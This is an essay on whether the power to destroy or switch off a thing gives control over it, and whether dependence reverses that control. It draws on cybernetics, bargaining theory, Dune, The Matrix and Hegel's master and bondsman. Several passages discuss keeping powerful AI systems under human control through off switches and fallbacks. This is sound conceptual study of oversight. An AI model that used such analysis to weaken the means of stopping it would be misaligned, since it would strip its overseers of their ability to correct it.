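# Control as the power to destroy or switch off, and whether dependence reverses it

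## What control, switching off and dependence mean

Someone who can direct a machine, an animal or an organisation can usually stop it too, but it is possible to have the power to stop something without the power to direct it. A passenger who can reach a car's ignition, but not the wheel or the pedals, can stop the car but cannot choose where it goes. If the driver is heading for the wrong town, the passenger can only prevent them from getting there.

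An old claim, which many readers know from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, is that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. By this claim, the passenger is in charge because she can cut the engine. The usual reply is that her dependence on the ride weakens that control. If she has a train to catch and no other way to the station, she would miss it by cutting the engine, so her power to do so gives her little control. Some people go further and hold that control then passes to the driver.

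The dispute has practical consequences for artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, able to write, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most users have no copy of the model and reach it over the internet, through servers that its maker or a cloud company runs, so either company can cut them off.

### Steering and stopping

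Steering a thing means putting it into whichever of its possible states one wants, as a driver does with a car. Stopping power is the ability to destroy a thing or switch it off, whether or not one can also steer it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control as steering. In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, he says that A controls B exactly when A can put B into any state that A chooses from B's "normal range of states". *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, quotes this definition and takes it to require both that A has intentions about B's state and that A can bring that state about.

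Destroying a car does not count as controlling it by Dennett's test, because wreckage is not one of a car's normal states. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby drew the same line for a mouse chased by a cat. The mouse still counts as a living mouse if it crouches, turns its head or loses an ear, but not if it is in four separate pieces. Switching the car off does somewhat better, since being parked with a cold engine is a normal state. But it is only one state, and Dennett requires the controller to be able to put the car into any of its normal states.

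Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, added that causing something is different from controlling it, and gave ballistic trajectories as an example. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't control it after letting go. Somewhat similarly, the passenger who cuts the engine makes the car stop, but where it stops depends on the slope, the speed and the driver.

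The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield states the contrast mathematically in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014). Let C\* be the state somebody wants and 0 a dead state. What Butterfield calls culling leaves C\* unchanged and sends every other state to 0. Conforming sends every state to C\*. The passenger can cull. She lets the car run if the driver is going to the right town and switches off the engine otherwise, so she gets the journey she wants only when the driver has already chosen it.

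Company law calls a position like hers negative control, and US merger rules do not treat it as control. In an answer published by the FTC (2004), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission agreed that a shareholder who had sold down from 55% to 45% of a company did not control it, even though the shareholder could still appoint three of its eight directors and veto every decision that needed board approval. The answer covers only filing requirements before a merger, but the reasoning carries over fairly well, because a veto lets its holder block any plan but not put one into effect.

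### How much a switch can do

Engineers have a precise condition related to Dennett's. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman called a system controllable if, from any starting state, some series of inputs will bring it to any other state in a finite time. Kalman also gave a test for linear systems, in which the state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu when the controller applies the input u. The test combines the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side into one matrix, where n is the number of state variables. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means that the inputs can push the state in n independent directions.

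Suppose the passenger has the throttle as well as the ignition. The car points east, there is no friction, and the two variables are its eastward and northward speeds. The throttle changes only the eastward speed, so she cannot use it to go north. In the test, B is the column (1, 0) and A is zero, so the combined matrix has rank one rather than the required two.

Kalman's condition concerns which states a controller can reach. Ashby's concerns how many different things the controller can do. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set it out as a game on a table. A disturbance picks a row, a regulator who sees the row picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible, and must therefore switch to a new column with every new row, because staying in a column guarantees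 a new outcome. With three columns, the regulator has used them all by the third row, and the fourth row may force a second outcome. One outcome can cover at most as many rows as there are columns, so with r rows and c columns there are at least r/c different outcomes. In logarithms,

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator),

where V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

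A switch with two positions has a variety of one bit. Ten disturbances have a variety of log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, so at least 2.3 bits get through, which means at least five different outcomes when the goal is one. If each disturbance needs its own response, the regulator needs ten responses but has only two. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the same requirement: there must be at least as many counteractions as disturbances. A better-made switch would not help, because, as Ashby pointed out, the law concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on the properties of any machine, so no invention can overturn it.

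An off switch breaks the law's assumption that no outcome repeats within a column, and this supports the destruction claim. In the "off" column, every row has the same outcome, a stopped machine. Ashby allowed for such repeats by lowering the floor by a further log k if each outcome occurs k times in a column. With ten rows and ten repeats, the floor disappears, and whoever holds the switch can stop the machine whatever the disturbance, but stopping is the only outcome they can guarantee. If they want the machine to run in some particular way, the "on" column supplies that outcome in at most one row out of ten.

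Whether the power to switch something off is enough for control depends largely on the holder's goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the off switch can be enough for an inspector whose only goal is to keep a faulty crane from lifting anything, but not for the passenger who wants to reach the station. For some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, stopping would cause an accident, so an off switch doesn't serve even the goal of preventing harm.

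A switch gives more control when someone can use it repeatedly. A thermostat, one of Ashby's examples of regulation, can keep a water bath between 36 and 37°C with a heater that is either on or off, because it can switch the heater again and again. One flick carries one bit, while ten in a row can form 1,024 different patterns. This is a reason to distinguish switching off from destroying. An off switch is any means of halting a system, whether a button or a legal order, and whoever uses it can usually undo it, whereas a system can be destroyed only once. Even a reusable switch controls only what running and stopping the system can change. The passenger could hold the car to a low average speed by cutting and restarting the engine, but she could not make the car turn.

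Destruction can also steer a population if there is a supply of replacements. In a toy model of natural selection, Butterfield culls every individual that is not in the wanted state and replaces it with one in a random state. After enough rounds the whole population is in the wanted state, although nobody has altered any individual. If one replacement in ten is in the wanted state, about 35% of the population is still in the wrong state after ten rounds, and about 1% after 44. A firm does the same when it drops one supplier after another until it finds a punctual one. The method is slow, and it works only if there are other suppliers.

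### Removal and threat

The passenger can also threaten the driver. "Turn left or I cut the engine" may well get her to the station. Removal means using stopping power to end what a thing is doing, as when firefighters put out a fire. A threat uses the prospect of stopping to change how someone behaves. It works only on a party that minds the loss, understands the demand and can comply, so it would not work on a fire. For the same reason, a threat to switch off a machine may have no effect on the machine's behaviour but a large effect on its owner's.

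Threats get around Ashby's limit. The switch still has two positions, but the passenger can describe any route she likes and needs the switch only to give the driver a motive to follow it. The destruction claim probably sounds right to so many people because they picture a victim who heeds threats. But a threat works only if the driver believes it. A driver who knows about the train will doubt that the passenger means it, and if she does cut the engine, she has used up the threat and is stranded. Removal doesn't depend on the driver's belief, but the passenger loses just as much by it.

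Whether anyone will stop a thing depends on ability, authority and willingness, which different people may hold. A night guard may know where a factory's main breaker is but have no right to touch it, while a director may have the right but not know where it is. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* cites the philosopher Deane Baker's point, which applies to the director, that exerting control requires knowing how. Soldiers often use "control" to mean authority alone. A military definition quoted by Chin and colleagues describes it as a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. The sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, retold in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on people and machines, has authority without ability. He enchants a broom to do the chores, cannot make it stop, and chops it in half with a hatchet, which leaves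 him with two brooms.

Willingness is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an unwilling person still has the switch. In *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1988) complained that Dennett was never concrete enough about what "can" means, and offered a definition from earlier work with Patrick Hayes. One automaton can put another into a given state if some sequence of signals on its output lines would do it. If it never sends those signals, it still can, "but it won't". The same is true of a factory manager who could throw the breaker but never will, because the day's orders would go unfilled.

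### Dependence and what it does to control

Dependence is how much one party needs what another supplies, given what else could supply it. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence of dependence unless the alternatives are known. A household whose only source of water is a well depends on it heavily. Connecting the house to the mains reduces that dependence, even if the family keeps using the well as much as before.

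The cost of shutdown is what a person loses by stopping a system. Suppose a baker's oven earns her £1,000 a day, and a fault in it has begun to ruin £500 worth of bread daily. Stopping it for repair costs £1,000 a day, twice what the fault costs, so she keeps baking. A fallback is a tested way of doing the work after the system is off, such as another supplier, an older version or human skill. If the baker has an old oven that she lights every month, and it can bake £700 worth of bread a day, stopping the faulty one costs her only £300 a day. That is less than the £500 she loses to the fault, so she switches it off. She is equally able to switch the oven off in both cases, but the fallback makes it worth doing. An old oven that nobody has lit for six years is not a fallback, because nobody knows whether it works.

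Control is weakened when a party keeps its stopping power but would lose too much by using it. For example, an employer whose accounts only one bookkeeper understands can dismiss her at any time, but will not do so in the month before the tax deadline. Control is reversed when the party depended on can direct the other by withholding what it supplies or setting conditions on it. The bookkeeper reverses it if she says she will finish the accounts only if she can choose her own hours and assistant, and the employer gives way.

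Dependence can weaken control without reversing it, and people who argue from dependence tend to understate the difference. A family that depends on its boiler in January can't switch it off without going cold, but the boiler doesn't direct anyone. For control to reverse, the party depended on must be able to withhold something and must want something in return. Reversal can also be partial. An employer who depends on a bookkeeper may still decide whether she has a job, while she decides when she comes in. *Control*, a 1996 Principia Cybernetica Web entry by Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen and two colleagues, treats control as running one way. The controller may change a system S in any way, "including the destruction of S", while the system affects the controller only through what the controller perceives. Where two parties control each other, the entry describes two such relations side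 by side.

Some writers hold that people can lose control to machines that make no demands. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* takes this view from the political theorist Langdon Winner. People adopt a technology to improve their lives, come to depend on it, and end up arranging their lives around its upkeep. For example, users work around software bugs for so long that they forget the bugs were mistakes. This is only an illustration, and it shows users' control weakening rather than passing to someone else, since nobody is giving them orders. Chin and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by a different argument. They say people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when courts have to cope with a flood of AI-generated fake evidence. Where somebody does set conditions, it may be the machine's supplier, such as the only company that sells fuel for a boiler its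 owner needs in winter.

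## The spice in Dune and the machines of Zion

### Paul's threat to the spice

In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), Paul Atreides has much the same hold over his enemies as a sole supplier has over its customers, except that he threatens to end the supply for good. The spice is a drug that comes only from the desert planet Arrakis. The Spacing Guild has a monopoly on travel between the stars, and its navigators take the spice to see a little way into the future and choose a safe course. They are addicted to it and would die slowly without it. Paul's father ruled Arrakis until his enemies killed him, and Paul now leads the Fremen, the planet's desert people.

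Paul has worked out how to destroy the spice, which depends on the life cycle of the planet's giant sandworms. The Fremen drown small worms to make a poison called the Water of Life. If they planted enough of it above a mass of spice that was still forming, it would start a chain reaction and kill the creatures from which both worms and spice develop. Paul orders scouts to find such a mass.

At the climax, Paul has just beaten the Emperor's troops, and a fleet of rival noble houses is waiting above the planet for the Guild's permission to land. Two Guild agents threaten him with an embargo. Paul tells them to send the fleet home, or he will end spice production forever. One of them asks whether he is mad, then concedes that he could do it but says he must not. They ask to talk privately, Paul refuses, and they walk over to the transmitter to give the order.

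Paul's maxim circulates in several versions, two of them his own. When he first thinks of the plan, he says, "He who can destroy a thing has the real control of it." He tells the Guild agents, "The power to destroy a thing is the absolute control over it." Goodreads' *Dune Quotes* attributes "The people who can destroy a thing, they control it" to the novel, but this matches neither scene.

All three versions are about control of the thing itself. Paul gets something slightly different, which is power over the Guild, because its navigators depend on the spice. His threat makes the fleet leave, but it doesn't make the desert yield more spice or yield it anywhere else. If the navigators could use another drug, Paul could burn every gram on Arrakis and the fleet would stay. He describes his position better a minute later, when he compares the Guild to a village beside a river and himself to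 someone who has built a dam that the villagers can't destroy without destroying the river.

The dam also explains why Paul threatens to destroy the spice instead of refusing to sell it. If he only refused, an army could seize the spice fields and get the spice anyway.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson had published a theory that fits Paul's position three years before the novel came out. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relation and not of a person, so that "X has power" is an empty statement until one says over whom. His basic equation is

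power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become easier to reach without A. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. A can therefore have power without using it, and that power shows only when A demands something that B doesn't want to do. The Guild cares enormously about spice and can't get it anywhere else, so its dependence on whoever holds Arrakis is about as high as it can be.

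Emerson reported two experiments that fit the equation. People conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them. The experiments are evidence about small groups, though he meant the theory to cover nations too.

The equation also holds in the other direction. Arrakis needs the Guild's ships, so the Guild has some power over Paul, and its threat of an embargo is serious. If the two sides depended on each other equally, each could still get the other to do a great deal. Who gives the orders depends on the difference between their power over each other, which Emerson called a power advantage. He illustrated it with two children who take turns because they have only each other to play with. When a third child moves in and befriends one of them, that child needs the old playmate less and slowly comes to dominate their games, perhaps without either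 of them understanding why.

Emerson thought such unequal relations were unstable, and he derived four ways of rebalancing them. The weaker side can care less about what the stronger side supplies, or find it elsewhere. It can make the stronger side care more about what it gets in return, for instance by giving it status. Or it can cut off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by joining with others in the same position, as workers do in a trade union.

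The Guild cannot use the first two options, because its navigators are addicted to spice and Arrakis is the only source. Its agents try the other two, through a private compromise and an embargo. The compromise would presumably mean offering Paul something he values, and the embargo, with the noble houses' fleet overhead, would leave him with nobody else to deal with. Paul blocks both by refusing to negotiate and by making the fleet's departure his first demand.

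The weaker side can also start to mind its situation less. Emerson called this cost reduction and distinguished it from the four balancing operations, because it makes one demand easier to bear but leaves the weaker side open to the next. If the Guild persuaded itself that it had never liked the noble houses, sending their fleet home would hurt less, but Paul could threaten the spice again.

### Whether the Guild should believe him

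The equation leaves out whether B believes that A would carry out the threat. The passenger with a train to catch had this problem when she threatened to cut the engine, and it is one of the main subjects of the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling's remedy was for the threatener to arrange beforehand to be unable to back out, or to lose a great deal by doing so. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat that way, so its enemy has more reason to believe that it will fight.

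Suppose Paul would lose 60 by destroying the spice, since he and the Fremen use it too, and 100 by backing down, because the fleet would land and he would probably lose everything. The Guild would lose 100 if the spice were destroyed and 30 if it sent the fleet home. If the Guild refuses, Paul will destroy the spice, because he would rather lose 60 than 100. The Guild can foresee this and would rather lose 30 than 100, so it yields. Paul loses nothing, because he never has to carry out the threat.

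Now suppose that Paul would lose 120 by destroying the spice. If the Guild refused his demand, he would do better to back down, and the Guild would know it, so the fleet would stay. Yet he could still destroy the spice, so by his own maxim he would have the same absolute control as before.

The Guild needn't be certain that Paul would act. If it puts the chance at p, it loses 100p on average by refusing, and it should yield whenever p is above 0.3. So even if Paul would lose 120 by acting, he might win by seeming slightly irrational, which Schelling noticed can be an advantage in bargaining. Paul does tell the agents that he might destroy the spice "out of pure spite... or out of ennui". Herbert also helps him by giving the navigators foresight. According to Paul, they can see a blank wall ahead if they disobey, so unlike the targets of almost all real threats, they don't have to estimate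 p.

Emerson's and Schelling's ideas together imply that the most Paul can demand is the Guild's loss if he carried out his threat, multiplied by the probability p that he would do so. At p = 1, he can demand anything that costs the Guild less than 100. At p = 0.4, the limit is 40, which is enough to send the fleet home but not to secure free passage for all his armies, if that would cost the Guild 50.

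The Guild could have escaped Paul's threat in two ways. With a secret stockpile that cut its loss from 100 to 20, it would have lost less by refusing than by yielding, even if Paul meant what he said. It could also have offered him a safe and wealthy exile. If he then lost only 50 by backing down, he would have preferred that to losing 60 by carrying out the threat, and the threat would no longer have been credible. This may be his best reason not to hear the Guild's agents out.

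### Arendt's objection

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt would have denied that Paul has power over the Guild. In *On Violence* (1970) she defined power as people's ability to act together, which a group has only while it holds together. Violence relies on implements instead. She granted that a gun can produce instant obedience, but argued that it can't make people act together, so violence can destroy power but never create it.

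The novel supports Arendt in one respect. Paul can't poison the desert alone. He needs scouts to find the forming spice and other Fremen to make the poison, and they do it because they believe in him. His threat to the Guild thus draws on power in her sense, which he had built up over years in the desert.

The best reply to Arendt is that she grants Paul the obedience he wants. He wants the fleet to leave and doesn't need the Guild to agree. A frightened Guild can also do constructive work for him, such as carrying freight and passengers. Her conclusion that destruction can't create power follows largely from her definition of power. Someone who only wants to know whether Paul controls the Guild can accept that definition and still conclude that he does.

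Her argument is more convincing about how long such control lasts. A Guild that lives under Paul's threat has a strong reason to pay for a search for another drug, and by Emerson's theory Paul's power would shrink as the search succeeded. Authority that a group supports probably lasts longer, but it covers fewer demands. In Emerson's example, a dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer.

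### The engineering level of Zion

Paul can destroy something that other people need more than he does. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the Wachowskis' second film about a war between people and machines, the people of Zion, the last human city, could destroy the machines that sustain them, but they live deep underground and would suffocate without them. Councillor Hamann, a member of the city's governing council, takes the hero, Neo, down to the engineering level, where hardly anyone goes unless something breaks. Hamann remarks that the machines there are keeping the city alive while other machines are coming to kill everyone in it.

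Neo says the two kinds of machine differ because people control the ones in Zion and could shut them down if they wanted to. Hamann cheerfully agrees that this must be control and that the people could smash the machines to bits, but adds that they would then have to think about what would happen to their light, heat and air. When Neo asks whether his point is that people and machines need each other, Hamann says he has no point.

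A Physics Forums user called maximus agreed with Neo and offered a "basic" definition in which whoever has the power to destroy an object controls it. Both treat that power as enough for control. Kurka (2025), in *On the Prerequisite of Control*, a preprint about keeping powerful AI systems under control, treats it as a requirement, holding that control is meaningful only if the controller keeps the ability to irreversibly disable or destroy the controlled party.

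Kurka treats the power to destroy something or switch it off as a requirement for control, but meeting that requirement isn't enough to give someone control. Paul can destroy the spice and the people of Zion can switch off their machines, yet only Paul gains anything from this power. He can use it as a threat because others would mind losing the spice and he could bear the loss himself. The people of Zion have nobody to threaten in this way, and they couldn't bear to lose the machines.

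Even as a requirement, Kurka's condition looks too strong. A railway signaller steers trains but has no means of destroying one. Kurka could answer that the signaller relies on drivers who obey signals, whereas a more powerful agent might stop obeying. That is a good reason to want some way of stopping such an agent, but a weaker reason to insist that the stop be irreversible, since cutting off its electricity would stop it for as long as the power stayed off. Destruction has the advantage that nobody else can later switch the agent back on.

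Kurka infers that any safety built on control implies "a latent right to kill", and finds this troubling when the same reasoning is applied to humans and finally to children. But being able to do something doesn't give anyone a right to do it. A nurse could kill a patient and plainly has no right to. Parents also guide their children every day without relying on the ability to kill them, which is a reason to doubt Kurka's premise that control requires the power to destroy.

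### Depending on a machine that wants nothing

Suppose that Zion would lose 100 by smashing its machines, and that the machines want nothing and so would lose nothing. Threatening the machines would then have no effect. Smashing them would stop any harm they were doing, but it would make sense only if that harm were greater than 100. Hamann is therefore right that the city's power to stop its machines is worth little to it in ordinary times.

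Neo is still right that people control these machines, though not for the reason he gives. The engineers can steer them by opening a valve, slowing a fan or turning the heating down. By Dennett's definition, a well-kept air plant is therefore under control even if the city could never safely switch it off. If the engineers could no longer adjust the plant and could only smash it, Neo's argument would be just as strong, but the people of Zion would be in serious danger.

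The city's dependence makes its people vulnerable to the machines' failure, as a farmer is to drought, but it doesn't give the machines control over them. Emerson's equation would convert the people's dependence of 100 into a power of 100 for the machines, but he wrote it for actors, by which he meant persons and groups. His test for power is whether one actor can get another to do something it resists. An air pump makes no demands, so if it fails, the people can't get it going again by giving in to it.

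The city's vulnerability can still give control to someone who does have aims. If only one crew understands the air plant, it can threaten to stop work unless the city grants a privilege that would leave the city worse off by 40. If the city believes the threat, it should grant the privilege to avoid a loss of 100. Control has then reversed, but it has passed to the crew rather than to the plant. Schelling's problem also arises again, because the crew breathes the same air. The city may well doubt the threat unless the crew members have masks or are desperate.

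The enemy machines outside Zion do have aims, and later in the film Neo appeals to their dependence on people. They keep most of humanity in a simulated world, the Matrix, and draw energy from the sleepers' bodies. When the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, says that humanity may die out, Neo answers that the machines wouldn't allow it because they need people to survive. Movie Mistakes quotes the Architect's reply: "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept." If the machines would lose 25 by switching to another source of energy, they would refuse any demand that would make them lose more than 25, however much they use people now. So even a party with aims escapes most of the other side's control if it has a good enough fallback.

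Emerson wondered whether two people who depend heavily on each other could be "controlled by the relation itself", which is close to Winner's view of people and their machines. Using "control" in this loose sense is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the machines are giving orders.

The difference matters most when the people of Zion want to improve their position. Two of Emerson's four remedies would help them, since they could learn to need less heat or build a second air plant. The other two, giving status and forming a union, work only on someone who wants something, so they would have no effect on a pump.

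## The master who depends on the slave

A slave, unlike Zion's air plant, wants things and can refuse to work. If control ever passes to the party depended on, we would expect it to pass from masters to slaves. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel discusses masters and slaves in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), better known as *Phenomenology of Spirit*. His argument is stranger and more limited than many readers think when they credit him with proving that control passes to the slave.

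### Hegel's lord and bondsman

Hegel starts from the claim that people are fully self-conscious only if other self-conscious beings recognise them as such. He imagines two strangers who meet and lack this recognition. Each is certain of his own freedom but sees the other as little more than an object in the way. To prove his independence, each tries to show that he isn't tied to anything, even his own life, so he risks it by trying to kill the other.

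If one of Hegel's two fighters kills the other, he has shown that he would risk death, but the only witness is dead and can't give him the recognition he wanted. Killing therefore defeats his purpose more thoroughly than destroying the spice would defeat Paul's in *Dune*. Paul would suffer for it, but he would at least have denied the spice to his enemies.

The winner does better if the other man surrenders to save his life. The winner then becomes the lord and the loser his bondsman, who has no rights and no contract with his lord, according to Cambridge University Press's blog. The lord's power to kill now serves as a threat, which gets him both obedience and recognition.

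The lord no longer has to struggle with the material world. If he wants bread, the bondsman grows the grain and bakes the loaf, and the lord eats it. But the lord has lost some of the independence he fought for, because he now gets things only through another person's work. The recognition he receives also disappoints him, because it comes from someone whose opinion he doesn't respect. Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal", because the bondsman recognises the lord as a free person but the lord doesn't recognise the bondsman as one.

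The bondsman, meanwhile, learns from fear, service and work. In the fight he feared for his whole existence, not just for some possession, and Hegel thinks that such deep fear loosens his attachment to everything he had taken for granted. Serving the lord teaches him to set aside his own desires. The things he makes also last, whereas the lord's enjoyment ends with the meal. When he looks at a table he has made, he sees his own skill in it and discovers that he has a mind of his own. Hegel insists that he needs the fear as well as the work, because a craftsman who has known only slight anxiety acquires mere stubbornness and a narrow cleverness.

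The bondsman never gives the lord an order. When Hegel writes that bondage will turn into "real and true independence", he is describing a change in how the bondsman understands himself, not predicting a revolt. The book then turns to Stoicism, the ancient philosophy that says a person can be free in thought even in chains. According to Cambridge University Press, Marxists, though not Marx himself, made the reversal of the two roles a central message of the book, and some scholars think the passage is about the parts of a single mind. The popular version is closer to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote that anyone who believes himself the master of others is more of a slave than they are.

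### Masters who don't mind

The philosopher Joe Saunders doubts even that lordship defeats itself. In *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025), he points out that needing a bondsman in order to be a lord is a very weak kind of dependence. A man who kicks Saunders's bicycle whenever he passes it depends on Saunders for a bicycle to kick, which gives Saunders no power over him. Relying on the bondsman's work is more serious, but a lord doesn't depend on that work very much if he could farm well himself and prefers not to, or if he can buy another bondsman next week.

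Recognition from an inferior is a defeat only for a master who wanted something better. Saunders takes this point from Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist who wrote about colonial racism. Fanon's masters want work from the slave, not recognition, and they laugh at what goes on in the slave's mind. Masters who do want respect can get it from one another, as the members of a slave-owning class can. They still depend on other people, but there is no reason to think they all wanted complete independence. Saunders concludes that mastery is wrong because it dominates somebody, even when it suits the master perfectly.

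Cunniff, writing in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, thinks the recognition reading and the dependence reading both miss Hegel's point. On Cunniff's reading, the master wants complete control over what Aristotle called a "living tool". By making control his highest aim, he gives supreme value to a slave he regards as a mere means, much as King Midas ended up with nothing but gold. This would make the master's life hollow, but the slave would still obey him.

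### The kindly master

Republican political theory, which takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome, helps explain how a lord can need a bondsman and still control him. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Philip Pettit, probably the theory's best-known living defender, holds that one agent dominates another's choice by having the power to interfere in it more or less at will. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it with a worse one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. An employer who could sack a worker for her political remarks dominates her choice of whether to make them, even if he lets her speak freely at election time, because she still speaks with his permission. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traced the idea to a Roman image of a slave whose kind and gentle master lets him do much as he likes, but who is unfree because he has a master.

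Like the factory manager who never throws the breaker, the kindly master has a power he doesn't use. But the manager holds back because he would lose by using it, whereas the master is only being kind and could change his mind tomorrow without losing anything. For this reason the republican theorist Frank Lovett denies that powerful people can reduce domination by restraining themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans look instead for outside checks, such as laws that make interference risky. Critics reply that domination would then be everywhere, since a gentle giant could overpower almost anyone he meets. Republicans can answer that the giant would go to prison for overpowering someone, whereas a Roman master would not go to prison for doing the same to his slave.

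In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which somebody else wields arbitrary power. He measures this dependence by how much a person would lose by leaving, which is not quite the same as needing what the other side supplies. A slave may want nothing that his master provides and still depend on him completely in this sense, because slave-catchers would kill him if he ran. A master can increase that dependence by hiring more slave-catchers, but the slave usually has no similar way to make it harder for the master to do without him.

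A master's dependence on a slave gives the slave power only if the slave can withhold his work without suffering more than he can bear. Suppose a mill owner would lose 40 units if his enslaved miller stopped work, because training another would take months. The miller wants Sundays off, and the owner would lose 20 by agreeing. If the miller were free, he could threaten to leave, and the owner would agree to avoid the larger loss. But this owner can flog the miller until he goes back to work, which would harm the owner by 5 and the miller by 60. The miller foresees this and works on Sundays. If the law then bans flogging and lets the miller leave, he gets his Sundays off, although the owner needs him as much as before.

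The owner's dependence protects the miller to some extent, since killing him would lose the owner 40, which is more than he can bear. But it gives the owner no such reason to let the miller choose his food, live with his wife or travel to the next town, and the owner can still control him through lesser punishments. People who argue that dependence undoes mastery tend to consider only whether the master could bear to lose the slave, but most of a master's orders don't risk that loss.

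Slaves who act together are in a stronger position. The workers on a plantation could ruin it by all stopping at once, but each has good reason to hold back unless he expects the others to join him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a class of students who could drive their professor from the room if they all rose together. They don't dominate the professor, because none can count on the rest. Lovett would call them a "latent team" only if they had solved this problem or were about to. Slave codes in the American South restricted meetings, which makes sense if owners feared that their slaves would organize.

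Two people can also have power over each other at the same time. Andreas Schmidt, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, imagines two equally skilled gunslingers and says that each dominates the other because each could kill the other at will. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that they are at each other's mercy but that neither dominates, because domination requires unequal status. On either account, each man's power leaves the other's intact. Similarly, an enslaved miller who could burn down the mill may be treated better because his owner fears him, but he is still enslaved.

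### From slaves to machines

In *The tragedy of the master*, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh (2015) applied Hegel's argument to automation. Responding to warnings that robots will enslave people, he argued that the main problem is that people will remain masters, and that automation threatens to make them vulnerable, alienated and automated. A farmer with milking robots, for example, is vulnerable because she couldn't milk two hundred cows by hand if the robots failed, and alienated because she no longer handles the animals. She becomes automated as machines take over more of her life, including its social side, perhaps by answering her neighbours' messages.

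Coeckelbergh defines work as "mixing one's labour with nature". By this definition, the farmer is working when she repairs a robot, but not when she watches the robots on a screen. Repair takes know-how and leaves her less alienated. A surgeon who operates through a robot also performs much of the action herself. How much a master loses therefore depends on which part of the job the machine takes over.

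In *Master and Slave*, Kim, Maimone and colleagues (2021) also drew on Hegel but were franker about where the comparison fails. Hegel's lord comes across the bondsman by chance, whereas people build AI and set its purposes. They argued that AI has no desires and gets no satisfaction from its work, so the danger comes from people who let machines do everything for them and sink into a life of consumption. They saw nothing wrong with depending on a bomb-disposal robot, but worried about people who stop learning languages or memorising poems because a device will do it for them.

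Several steps of Hegel's argument need a being that seeks recognition, so they don't apply to a milking robot. The robot has no life to stake in a fight. If the farmer smashes it, she can buy another, and she hasn't destroyed the only being who could recognize her as free. The robot doesn't gain what the bondsman gains either, since it has never feared for its existence and won't discover a mind of its own through work. The engineers who build and repair it come closest to the bondsman's position, because they acquire skills that the farmer lacks and can charge her more for them.

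*The Master/iSlave Dialectic* (2016) defends the opposite view, that a technological object can take the place of the other person in Hegel's story. Its evidence is that soldiers name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. This shows how attached soldiers can become to robots. But Hegel thought recognition had to be mutual, and wrote that "action from one side only would be useless". A soldier who grieves for a robot is imagining the robot's side of the relationship.

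The lord's reliance on the bondsman's work applies fully to machines, because he would rely on a watermill in the same way if it did the work. The loss of skill also applies, and though Hegel hardly mentions it, researchers have begun to measure it in doctors. Cunniff's Midas might apply too, as a manager who cares more about commanding robots than about anything they make. Reliance and lost skill can greatly weaken the farmer's control over her dairy, since she depends on the robots too much to switch them off and may forget how to adjust them. But neither can reverse that control, because the robots, like Zion's pumps, want nothing from her.

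### The people behind the machines

Coeckelbergh then criticised his own argument. He questioned whether people and technology should be described as masters and slaves at all, and objected to what this language assumes about the relation between them. He still found it useful because it draws attention to relations among people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses a job.

Republican theory supports this turn. Pettit holds that dominators must be aware of their power, which rules out a milking robot but not the company that made it. The hardest case for his view is probably a warehouse where software assigns the work, cuts the hours of anyone who falls behind and may even dismiss them. The workers usually can't contest its decisions. Some theorists call this domination by a system. Republicans answer that people dominate other people through systems, which seems right here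 because the warehouse company can change the targets or replace the software with a human manager.

The same is true of Kim and colleagues' main example of people slipping into servitude, social media. They describe how programmers combine techniques borrowed from slot machines, such as unpredictable rewards, with people's need for approval in ways that few users can resist. If users are anyone's servants here, they are the company's. The example also counts against their remedy, which is for people to cultivate virtues, particularly temperance. If few users can resist a product built to hold them, changing the product would be more promising.

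The computer scientist Joanna Bryson puts the duty on builders instead. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", not people you own. When she was working on a humanoid robot in the 1990s, colleagues kept telling her it would be wrong to unplug it, even though it didn't work at all. She thinks such sympathy wastes time and money that people need, and lets makers and owners shift the blame for what their machines do. In her view, builders should therefore make robots that nobody owes anything. They should back up each robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that no one hesitates to save a person instead of a robot from a fire.

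Bryson's rules would make robots easier to switch off, because an owner would feel no guilt and lose nothing unique. But they wouldn't provide a fallback. If the fault is in the software, the backup and the replacement robot will have it too, so a household that can't cook would go hungry whichever robot it switched off.

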